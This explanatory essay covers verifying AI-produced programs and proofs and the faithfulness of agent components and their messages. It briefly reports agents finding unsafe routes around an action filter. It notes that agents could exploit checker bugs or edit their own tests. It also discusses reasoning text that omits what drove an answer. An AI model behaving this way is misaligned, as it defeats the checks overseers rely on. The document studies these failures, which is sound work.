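When a language model writes a program that then runs without it, an engineer may only need to check the program, without knowing anything about the model. Computer scientists argued for taking this approach with compilers long before language models existed. Compilers translate the code people write into code that machines run, and they are so complicated that it is hard to be sure they contain no mistakes.

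### Checking each output

*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposes checking each translation a compiler produces, instead of proving in advance that the compiler always translates correctly. Such a proof is extremely hard, and every revision of the compiler means redoing it. In the proposed method, an analyser receives the original program and its translation. If it finds the translation correct, it writes a detailed proof, which a second, very simple program checks. If not, it produces a counterexample, a scenario in which the original and the translation behave differently.

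Their example is a program that reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number, giving for instance 3, 2, 1, 5, 4. The translation takes several small steps to produce each number, so the analyser compares the two programs only at the point where a number is complete. The translation C is correct for the original A if

I(‖C‖) ⊆ ‖A‖

Here ‖C‖ is the set of possible runs of the translation, I keeps only what an observer sees at the comparison points, and ‖A‖ is the set of observable runs that the original allows. The compiler doesn't appear in the formula, so how the compiler works makes no difference.

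*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applied a similar idea to programs from strangers. The owner of the computer that will run the program publishes a safety policy, and the stranger sends the program and a proof that it follows the policy. The computer independently determines what needs proving, then checks the proof. The owner has to trust only the checker and the policy. If someone alters the program on the way and the check still succeeds, the altered program also follows the policy.

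Such a check shows only that a program satisfies the policy. Necula's main example is a program that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that the program reads only permitted memory and that its result, if it finishes, is an integer. A program that always returned 0 would also pass, because the policy doesn't require the sum to be right.

A certifying algorithm supplies evidence, called a witness, for each of its answers (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010, *Certifying Algorithms*). A checker takes an input *x*, an answer *y* and a witness *w*, and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is correct for *x*.

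Suppose the warehouse manager wants to divide some chemicals between two rooms so that no two incompatible chemicals share a room. If this is possible, the witness is the division. If it's impossible, the witness is a ring with an odd number of chemicals, each incompatible with the next. Neighbors in the ring would have to be in different rooms, so the rooms would have to alternate around the ring, which can't work with an odd number. The manager can check the ring without knowing how the program found it, or why every impossible case contains one.

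McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but for many problems nobody had found a suitable witness. They also insist that the user has to understand why the witness proves the answer, so a simple checker isn't enough.

A short program can check the warehouse robot's plan by replaying the moves and confirming that each one is allowed and that the goal holds at the end. This works whether a planner or a language model wrote the plan.

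### Proofs written by AI

Mathematics is now the best case for checking outputs and ignoring their source. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP with a Lean version, and OpenAI released its own later the same day.

The theorem concerns two ways of calculating a number from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In general, both add up products of entries, with one entry from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find the determinant of a large table quickly. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

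The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the exact definitions in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication. VP contains the families of polynomials, with limited degree and number of variables, whose circuits grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. VNP contains certain very long sums of such polynomials, including the permanent. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of an *n* × *n* table needs a size of at least

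exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

where Ω means "at least in proportion to". OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both expressions eventually exceed every fixed power of *n*, though they are far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses.

Anthropic's proof is 70 pages long, and *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) gives the size of the Lean version as 324 files and roughly 73,000 lines. No mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic released it, but its correctness didn't depend on that. Aaronson describes the Lean versions as certifying correctness well beyond what a journal would normally demand, and nobody had to understand the models that found the proofs.

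### What a reader still has to check

Lean can check that a proof proves the formal statement in the file, but not that this statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, describes a short definition named after Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if all four numbers belong to ℕ and *n* is at least 3. This looks like the real theorem but is false, because ℕ in Lean includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem concerns only positive whole numbers. Lean accepts the definition but would reject any proof of the statement.

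The formal version of VP ≠ VNP could go wrong in a similar way. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A statement that the permanent is hard in every number system would therefore be false and impossible to prove. A mistake that weakens the statement is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the weaker statement. For example, Fortnow's definition lets a circuit reuse intermediate results as often as necessary. If the Lean definition didn't, the theorem would cover only a less powerful way of computing. A reader can look for such a mistake in the definitions without reading the proof.

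Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main result. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the Lean file and looked no further would wrongly conclude that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

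Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Lean's standard mathematical library. The definitions for the classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena reports not having met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

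Lean's developers have at least made it easier to keep the statement separate from the proof. According to Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, a tool called Comparator uses three files: a trusted file with the statement, one with the proof, and one listing the permitted axioms. A successful run guarantees, according to a copy of the instructions on ecosyste.ms, that the proof proves the statement in the trusted file, uses only the permitted axioms, and passes the kernel. A person therefore has to read only the trusted file and the definitions it uses.

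The warehouse manager is in a worse position than the mathematicians. A formal goal can differ from the instruction it is meant to express, just as a Lean statement can differ from a conjecture. But the mathematicians can compare the Lean statement with a written, agreed definition of the permanent, whereas nobody has written down exactly what "keep the fire exit free" means in this warehouse.

### Trusting the checker

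Even a person who reads every line of a program can be wrong about what it will do. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why by describing a compiler with two hidden tricks. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both tricks to that version. Someone can then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code and compile the clean code with the old compiler. The new compiler still contains both tricks, although they don't appear in its source code or in that of the password program.

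Thompson's attack was deliberate, but accidental faults in a toolchain can also make a careful reading useless. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's checkmarks beside it. The proof exploited a bug in a function that extracts part of a longer text, not a fault in Lean's kernel.

A more serious bug did affect the kernel. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians expect to be true. The conjecture is that you can start with any positive whole number and eventually reach 1 by repeatedly halving it if it's even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it's odd. Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda both accepted the disproof. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited two unrelated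 bugs, one in each program. The developers of nanoda had already fixed theirs, but Kumar had used a week-old version. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the other bug.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as evidence against independent checkers. Paulson knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and compared such checkers to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when you need it. But soon afterwards, an AI system from OpenAI helped find several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A second checker helps against ordinary mistakes, but it helps less if whoever writes the proof knows the weaknesses of both the kernel and the checker.

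Lean now includes con-leche, a checker with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain a bug. The developers therefore made another version in Rust, which uses a different compiler. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both compilers, so this is a good defence against accidents. It would also make Thompson's attack harder, because an attacker would have to corrupt both.

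When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Developers of other agents can't rely on their agents behaving this way, especially if the agents can edit their own tests. Even Comparator's instructions warn users not to compile the proof file beforehand, because compiling it might tamper with the trusted statement.

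### The limits of reading

The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Someone who read one line every two seconds for eight hours a day would need about 1,200 days to finish. This doesn't matter much for a proof, because Lean's kernel checks the proof and people need to read only the statement. Most programs that agents write have no short statement that covers everything people want from them, so someone has to read the program itself or rely on tests.

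Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 programmers working on large projects they knew well. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of generated code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. These figures show careful reading under favourable conditions, by experts on their own projects. The trial measured how long the work took, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the readers missed.

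Another problem is how often someone has to check. Necula counted it as an advantage that a computer has to check a program only once, however often it runs. Similarly, an engineer can spend a week on the warehouse's domain file, and every later job benefits. But the robot's parser writes a new goal file for every instruction. If the manager gives 40 instructions a day, someone has to read 40 files a day, and after a month without an error they will probably read them less carefully.

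A reader also can't notice that the file omits a requirement they haven't thought of, and rereading it more slowly would not help.

### A world model that people can audit

Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees from programs to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then produce a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that people can check. The AI system may be an opaque neural network, because people audit the world model and the specification instead.

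For the warehouse this seems feasible. The world model needs to cover only pallets, aisles, vehicles and people on foot, and its assumptions can be deliberately pessimistic. If nobody knows how long a forklift takes to turn, the model can allow any time from ten seconds to two minutes. A proof that holds for the whole range also holds for the real forklift, provided its turning time falls within that range.

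Andrew Dickson is much more doubtful in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof applies to a symbolic model, and what it implies about the world depends on how accurate the model is and how well people can measure the starting conditions. Proving that a system will not help cause a pandemic, for example, would require a far more detailed model of human biology than anyone has.

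Supporters can reply that AI could write these larger models. The proofs in Lean make this more plausible than it was in 2024, at least for the writing. But unlike a mathematical theorem, a model of a warehouse has to match physical facts, such as how long a forklift takes to turn. A proof checker wouldn't detect that the model had left out the slope of the loading ramp, and human auditors might miss it too if the model were a million lines long. Guaranteed Safe AI therefore looks most promising for narrow tasks in places that people can measure and control.

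### When checking is enough

Suppose *a* is something a model has written, S is a formal specification, and X is the set of situations that the check covers. People can rely on *a* without understanding the model if four conditions hold:

1. **The specification is complete.** Everything that satisfies S is acceptable to the people concerned.
2. **The checker is sound.** If it accepts *a*, then *a* satisfies S in every situation in X.
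3. **The artifact acts alone.** Once the model has finished, only *a* determines what happens.
4. **Use stays within the check.** Every situation that arises in practice belongs to X.

It follows that what happens in practice is acceptable. Any situation that arises is in X, *a* satisfies S there, and whatever satisfies S is acceptable. None of these premises is about the model, so the conclusion holds even if the model is unreliable or malicious.

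If the check is imperfect, the model matters again. Suppose a model writes a bad file with probability *b*, and the check misses a bad file with probability *m* but never rejects a good one. The share of bad files among those that pass is

bm / (bm + 1 − b)

If a check passes every good file and misses 10 percent of bad ones, about 1 percent of the files that pass will be bad when the model gets 10 percent of its files wrong, but about 9 percent will be bad when it gets half of them wrong. The engineer therefore needs to know how often the model makes mistakes, and whether they are the kind that the check tends to miss.

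The Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP comes close to meeting all four conditions, once someone has read the definitions. The robot's components do less well:

| | Complete specification? | Sound checker? | Acts without the model? | Use within the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal file | No, "keep" has no formal definition | Only for the plan, not for the file | Yes | Only if the domain file and camera readings are right |
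| Reward code | No | No | The policy acts, not the code | Not if the building differs from the simulator |
| Critic queried live | No | No | No | Every plan is new |

The goal file fails mainly on the first condition, and a person can address that failure. The file has only a few lines, so a manager who knew PDDL could read it before the robot moved and ask for an "always" constraint. Doing so would have prevented the blocked exit without anyone having to understand the parser, although it isn't a sound check.

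Reading is a much less effective way to check the reward code, and even a perfect check of that code would not verify the trained policy. The engineer could test the policy directly in thousands of simulated warehouses, but the results would be little evidence of how it would behave in a building whose layout differs from all of theirs.

The engineer can't check the critic's scores in advance, because the critic is a model that keeps running and produces a new score for each plan. There is also no formal definition of the right score for a plan. The engineer can only test the critic on other plans and hope that it behaves similarly on the next one.

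Checking every action of a running agent is a partial substitute for understanding the model, but it can fail badly. In a review, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle transactions, in which a filter blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Unlike a finished proof, a running agent can try another way past the checker. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the review's main claims as very weak, and this finding comes from a single study, so the figures may not hold for other agents.

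### Correct without being understood

Even when all four conditions hold, a correct artifact may leave people with little understanding. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but every submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. This requirement implies that the committee wants more than a checked proof.

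De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the theorem is true whatever people call the Lean file. But they are right that a certificate of correctness doesn't provide that insight.

People can sometimes get the insight afterwards by studying what the model produced. Aaronson mentions a new algorithm for connecting all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. AI produced the main ideas, and the three human authors verified them, then simplified and clarified them for the paper. Within a day of Anthropic's release, Computational Complexity outlined how the proof of VP ≠ VNP divides the problem into two cases, one of which uses diagonalisation, a very old technique. Readers of that outline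 learn something about why the theorem is true, but not why the model tried this route or what it would do with a different problem.

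## Do components do the job their label says?

An agent diagram helps explain behaviour only if each component does the job it is labelled with. The clearest test of this premise comes from neural module networks, a type of question-answering system introduced in 2016.

### Networks named find, filter and count

A neural module network answers a question by running several small networks in an order that suits the question. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is:

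```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

`find` should pick out every dog in the picture, `filter` should keep only the black ones, and `count` should count them. If the two counts are equal, the sentence is true. People can follow this program without knowing anything about neural networks.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether modules did the jobs their labels described. The system received two photographs and a sentence, and had to decide whether the sentence was true. An object detector first drew boxes around things in the photographs, and each module then gave every box a probability of belonging to its output. The researchers supplied the correct program for each sentence, so a wrong program couldn't cause a module's mistakes.

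For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. The researchers compared these with the modules' actual selections using the F1 score, which is 1 if a module selects exactly the right boxes and 0 if it selects none of them. The detector had missed some objects, so even perfect modules could have averaged at most 0.89.

| Version | Correct answers | Agreement with the labels (F1) |
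|---|---|---|
| One undivided network | 71.7% | no modules |
| Modules with a flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules with a simple `count` | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Simple `count`, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Simple `count`, modules trained beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Simple `count` with both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The version with the flexible `count` answered almost as well as the undivided network, but its modules hardly did the jobs their labels described. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet `count` still produced the correct number, three. A reader who saw only the program and the answer could not have detected the fault.

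### How the jobs got mixed up

The training data recorded only whether each sentence was true, not which boxes contained dogs, so the modules could divide the work in any way that produced the right answer. The flexible `count` module also received the visual features of the boxes, so it could detect the dogs without any useful output from `find`. The simple version received only the probabilities and positions of the boxes, so it depended on `find` and `filter` for everything else.

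Information also leaked in from the rest of the sentence. Modern language networks represent each word partly by the words around it, so in the phrase "red car" the numbers for "car" also carry information about "red". `find[car]` can then pick out only the red cars, which leaves `filter[red]` with nothing to filter out. In a sentence about llamas eating, `find[llamas]` selected no llamas, presumably because the llamas in the picture weren't eating. It did select the llamas when the researchers hid the other words.

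The most effective single remedy was training `find` and `filter` beforehand on other pictures whose objects people had labelled. Even with both remedies, agreement reached only about half the attainable maximum. Agreement was much better for common objects, with `find` averaging 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested a system that answers questions about written passages. When they removed the modules for sorting and comparing, `find[touchdown]` had to pick out the longest touchdown itself instead of listing them all. Adding a module that could answer any question directly raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, but the other modules did their jobs less well, partly because they got no training on the questions it answered. Designers who add a general-purpose component as a fallback may get the same trade-off.

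Evidence is mixed on whether modules that do their labelled jobs cope better with new combinations of jobs. On photographs, the system with the flexible `count` tended to do best on unfamiliar kinds of program, such as longer ones. On text, the researchers trained the system on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums, among others. Training the modules on their own outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. So a developer who wants a system that generalises has a reason to check the labels in some cases, but good generalisation doesn't prove that the labels are accurate.

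### Why training on the final answer isn't enough

A little algebra shows why final answers can't pin down what a component does. Suppose component *g* turns an input *x* into a message, and component *f* turns the message into an answer, f(g(x)). Now let *h* be any reversible way of scrambling messages. Replace the two components with

g′(x) = h(g(x))  and  f′(m) = f(h⁻¹(m))

The new pair scrambles the message and then unscrambles it, so it gives exactly the same answers as the old one. Training that scores only the answers therefore does not favor the pair whose messages match their labels. In practice, it will probably produce whichever pair is easiest to learn.

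Suppose engineers trained the warehouse robot's world model and heuristic together, and scored them only on how quickly the robot cleared the bay. If the heuristic kept underestimating the work involved in using aisle C, the world model could compensate by predicting that aisle C would be full. The plans would be good, but the trace would contain a false reason for them. If an engineer later corrected the heuristic, the world model would still predict that aisle C would be full, and the robot would avoid it unnecessarily.

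The obvious solution is to score the message as well. *Concept bottleneck models* are image classifiers built on this idea. As *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes them, one network predicts named concepts from an image, such as whether an X-ray shows bone spurs, and a second network uses only these predictions to estimate how severe the arthritis is. Developers can train the two networks separately or together. If they train them together, they minimise

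error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the labels matter. When λ is zero, only the answer counts, as it did for the modules with the flexible `count`.

### Named values with unnamed contents

Scoring the concepts doesn't guarantee that they contain only what their names suggest. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade knee X-rays using a single concept at a time. For one of the ten concepts, a network given the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.78, and a model whose two halves were trained separately had an error of 0.79. A model whose halves were trained together had an error of only 0.45, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. Its value for that one concept therefore contained a great deal of other information about the X-ray.

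Training the halves separately doesn't always prevent this. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that included no 4s or 5s. The correct answer was always no, so it couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. But the network's probabilities still varied from image to image, and a second network used them to classify digits as odd or even with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

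Passing on only "yes" or "no" would remove most of this extra information, but perhaps not all of it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about a picture.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give a way to measure how much a concept leaks about the answer. Let *c* be the true value of a concept, ĉ the model's prediction of it, and *y* the correct answer. The leakage is

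[I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)

or zero if this is negative. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer to begin with. A positive score means that the model's version of the concept reveals more about the answer than the real concept does.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a component does the job its label says. In one comparison, two models each predicted more than 99 percent of the concepts correctly and gave the right final answer about 99 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model did as well as a network trained on true values, but the other scored 30 percentage points lower than that network. The second model did worse with the true values because its second half relied on other information in the predictions.

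Parisini and colleagues describe how this could matter in medicine. A model that recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample might use the value labelled "tumour grade" to store evidence that the cancer has spread. A doctor who corrected the grade would also change the hidden evidence, and the new recommendation might have nothing to do with the correction.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a design that showed no sign of leakage in two tests, one of which shuffles the concepts to see whether the model can still predict the answer. An earlier design, which passes on continuous values, leaked strongly.

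### What accurate labels cost

Increasing λ raises the penalty on the scrambled version of a message, so training moves towards the labelled one. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero, and when λ was above about 10, the models often failed to learn the task properly.

The loss in accuracy varies a lot. On photographs, the modules with the best agreement gave 2.5 percentage points fewer correct answers than those with the worst. On text, training modules on their own outputs raised the answer score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The loss is much larger if the list of labels leaves out something the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two bird classifiers that each had 22 named concepts. The one that could use only these concepts identified 47.6 percent of the birds, while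 the one that also had 500 unnamed values identified 73.3 percent.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is therefore useful, as long as people can still correct the named concepts. During training, the method repeatedly replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, so the model learns to respond to corrections. The resulting classifier improved when people corrected its concepts. For most species, it also gave the most weight to nearly the same values as the classifier without leakage.

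This is a good argument for keeping the extra information separate and visibly unnamed. A person then at least knows that the named concepts don't explain everything. But the explanation is still incomplete, as Espinosa Zarlenga accepts. Someone who needs to know why the classifier chose one species over another may find that the reason lies in the 500 unnamed values.

Checking a component's label also requires examples of correct outputs. The warehouse camera supplies these for the world model with almost no human effort, but people would have to mark thousands of plans to produce them for the critic.

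### When the components are prompts

These experiments used small networks trained for one task. Many language-model agents avoid the problem of joint training because each component is a prompt and the model's weights stay fixed. But a prompt only describes a job, and the model may do that job badly or in a way that disrupts other components.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) studies five common components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each is a paragraph in the prompt. The planning paragraph, for example, is an instruction to work out what information is still needed before each action. Liu tested all 32 combinations on questions that require looking up several facts, and ran the most important combinations ten times each.

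With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, tools alone scored 0.233 out of 1 and all five components together scored 0.177. On a set of maths problems, the best combination (tools, reasoning and reflection) solved 43 percent, compared with 24 percent for all five. Adding the planning component lowered the average score on both tasks.

A component can do its labelled job and still make the agent worse. The planning component may have produced sensible plans that distracted the model from the question or used up its four permitted steps. Liu measured how each component affected the final score, whereas Subramanian and colleagues measured whether each module's output was right.

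The study also shows how hard it can be to judge components separately. In one run, tools alone scored 0.284. Adding reasoning lowered the score to 0.217, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.212. If these effects added up, an agent with both would have scored about 0.145, but it scored 0.271.

However, most of the gap between the expected and actual scores may be chance, since it shrinks from 0.126 to 0.045 when averaged over ten runs. Liu also found that a formula with one fixed effect for each component predicted the 32 scores better than a formula that included interactions between pairs. This is probably partly because the tools paragraph also contained the instructions for submitting an answer. Combinations without it scored below 0.1, and a single fixed effect captures that large difference well. The study is a reason to test components together, but it doesn't show that testing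 them separately is useless.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, the extra components no longer interfered. The agent scored 0.396 with one component and 0.398 with all five, so a diagram of the full agent would include four components that added almost nothing on this task.

### How much does the language model contribute?

Some agents leave less to the language model than their diagrams suggest. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, measured this in Collaborative Battleship, a game where a player searches for hidden ships on a grid. On each turn, the player can either shoot at a square or ask a question about the board (*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, 2025). In Jung and Son's version, the player has 40 shots and 15 questions, and some of the information is wrong.

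One agent has four layers. The first is ordinary code that tracks where the ships are likely to be and shoots at the most likely square. The second simulates possible shots and questions and picks the one that should narrow down the ships' positions most. The third changes the strategy by fixed rules if the agent's predictions keep failing, and the fourth can use a small language model to suggest the change. Each version of the agent played 54 games.

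| Agent | Turns that call a language model | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks likely positions | 0% | 50.0% |
| Adds planning | 0% | 74.1% |
| Adds changes of strategy by fixed rules | 0% | 55.6% |
| Adds changes suggested by a language model | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 mini without these layers | 100% | 77.8% |

Planning made the biggest difference, and it didn't use a language model. People can usually find out why this agent asked a particular question by reading its code. The table also shows that a stronger language model could play just as well by itself, so the result means only that a designer can sometimes get the same performance from parts that people can read.

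Each version played only 54 games, so the win rates are imprecise. The plausible ranges for the first two versions, 37 to 63 percent and 61 to 84 percent, overlap slightly. The third layer also changed how the agent used its questions, and the win rate fell to 57.4 percent even when the layer's strategy changes were switched off. The fall from 74.1 percent therefore doesn't show that changing the strategy was harmful. Battleship also suits this kind of explicit calculation unusually well, so the language model would probably matter more in most other tasks.

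### An accurate world model that didn't help

A component can also do its job perfectly but have little effect because the rest of the agent uses its output poorly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models a simulator where they could try an action before taking it. In the four agent tasks, which included moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes in a puzzle, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

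Six of the nine models did worse on average when they could use the simulator, and the two that improved gained only one or two percentage points. GPT-5 used it in 21 percent of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47 to 48 percent. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. When the researchers made the models simulate every action before taking it, average performance fell on all four tasks.

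Many failures came from models that kept simulating and replanning without getting closer to the goal. Tasks with more simulations also had lower success rates, although this could be partly because models simulate more when a task is difficult. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use a simulator better. But the experiment shows that an arrow from "world model" to "planner" in a diagram means only that the planner has access to predictions.

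Designers can remove this uncertainty by having ordinary code use the predictions. In the tree-search method RAP, for example, a program computes the choices from the predictions, so the language model can't ignore them. The warehouse robot's controller works similarly.

When a language model makes the choice, a written record at least lets people check whether the choice matches it. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes agents that play a game in which some players are secretly werewolves. Each agent has a record of whom it should suspect, so an engineer can see when it votes for someone else. The werewolves' opponents won more often with this record, but the agents' actions often didn't match it directly. The improvement may have come from the suspicions or from the different prompt.

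An engineer could test whether the component labelled "beliefs" influences the vote by changing its record and leaving everything else the same. If the record lists player 3 as the main suspect, the engineer could replace the name with player 5 and rerun the vote several times. If the votes don't shift towards player 5, the component has little influence on the vote, however accurate its contents are.

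## Do the messages between components carry the real reasons?

Even if changing the werewolf agent's record shifted its votes, the engineer wouldn't know why the agent had suspected player 3.

Many agents pass text from one component to the next, which seems to make their reasons readable. Each component is usually a separate call to a language model. The second call receives only the text in its prompt, not the first call's activations, so whatever the first component contributes has to be in that text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on a similar idea when they explain an agent's actions by its stored sentences.

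Suppose a language model also does the warehouse robot's planning. The critic rejects a plan with the message "Aisle C is too narrow for pallet 4", and the planner sends pallet 4 to aisle D instead. The message probably caused the change. But the critic may have rejected the plan because of a note from the night shift in its prompt, and produced the explanation about the aisle afterward. In that case the message explains the planner's choice but not the critic's, and the critic would reject the same plan again even after the engineer widened aisle C.

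### Answering subquestions separately

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a question among separate calls makes written reasoning a better match for what produced the answer. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. One example asks whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model answered in three ways:

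1. With a chain of thought, it reasoned step by step in one text and then answered.
2. With subquestions in one prompt, it asked itself when each band formed and answered both questions in the same text.
3. With subquestions in separate prompts, it answered each one without seeing the original question. A final prompt then combined the original question with all the answers.

The researchers couldn't observe the model's real reasoning, so they used indirect tests. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each step and checked whether the model already gave its final answer. A high score meant the model needed most of its reasoning. In the corruption test, the model inserted a mistake into one step, continued from there and answered again. In the bias test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The researchers never found this suggestion in the model's reasoning, so a fall in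 accuracy meant something outside the stated reasoning had influenced the answer.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one prompt | Subquestions, separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

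Separate prompts did best on all three tests but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. The bias was probably smaller because the user's suggestion can't affect the answer to a prompt that contains only the question of when Paramore formed. The suggestion could still influence which subquestions the model generated and how it combined the answers.

Putting the subquestions in one prompt made the answer depend much more on the text, but also made the wrong suggestion more harmful. So a text can strongly affect an answer while leaving out what shaped the text.

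In another bias test, the correct option in every worked example was "A", and the three methods hardly differed. The study covered only one model, now very old, and there seems to be no direct replication on newer ones. The corruption figures also need caution, because *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that such tests can measure where the reasoning states its answer rather than how much the model uses the steps. In a model with three billion weights, changing the format reduced the measured effect of late mistakes about 19-fold. The problem almost disappeared in a model with 32 billion weights.

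### Easy and hard tasks

How much the text affects the answer also depends on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a small model, Gemma 2, had solved correctly. They changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. The answer was then wrong 3.9 percent of the time on school maths, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On difficult arithmetic, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time.

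This experiment reasonably approximates what happens when one component passes a mistake to another. It suggests that the receiving component will often ignore the mistake when its own task is easy and follow it when the task is hard. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a similar pattern for larger models on easy tasks. Removing a single step changed fewer than 18 percent of answers for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4.

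However, text that a model ignores can still be true. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that a model may already know the answer and then write an accurate account of why it's right. If someone inserts a false step into that account, the model is sensible to ignore it. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their test measures whether the text drives the answer, not whether the text reports the computation behind it.

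### Reasons that omit the cause

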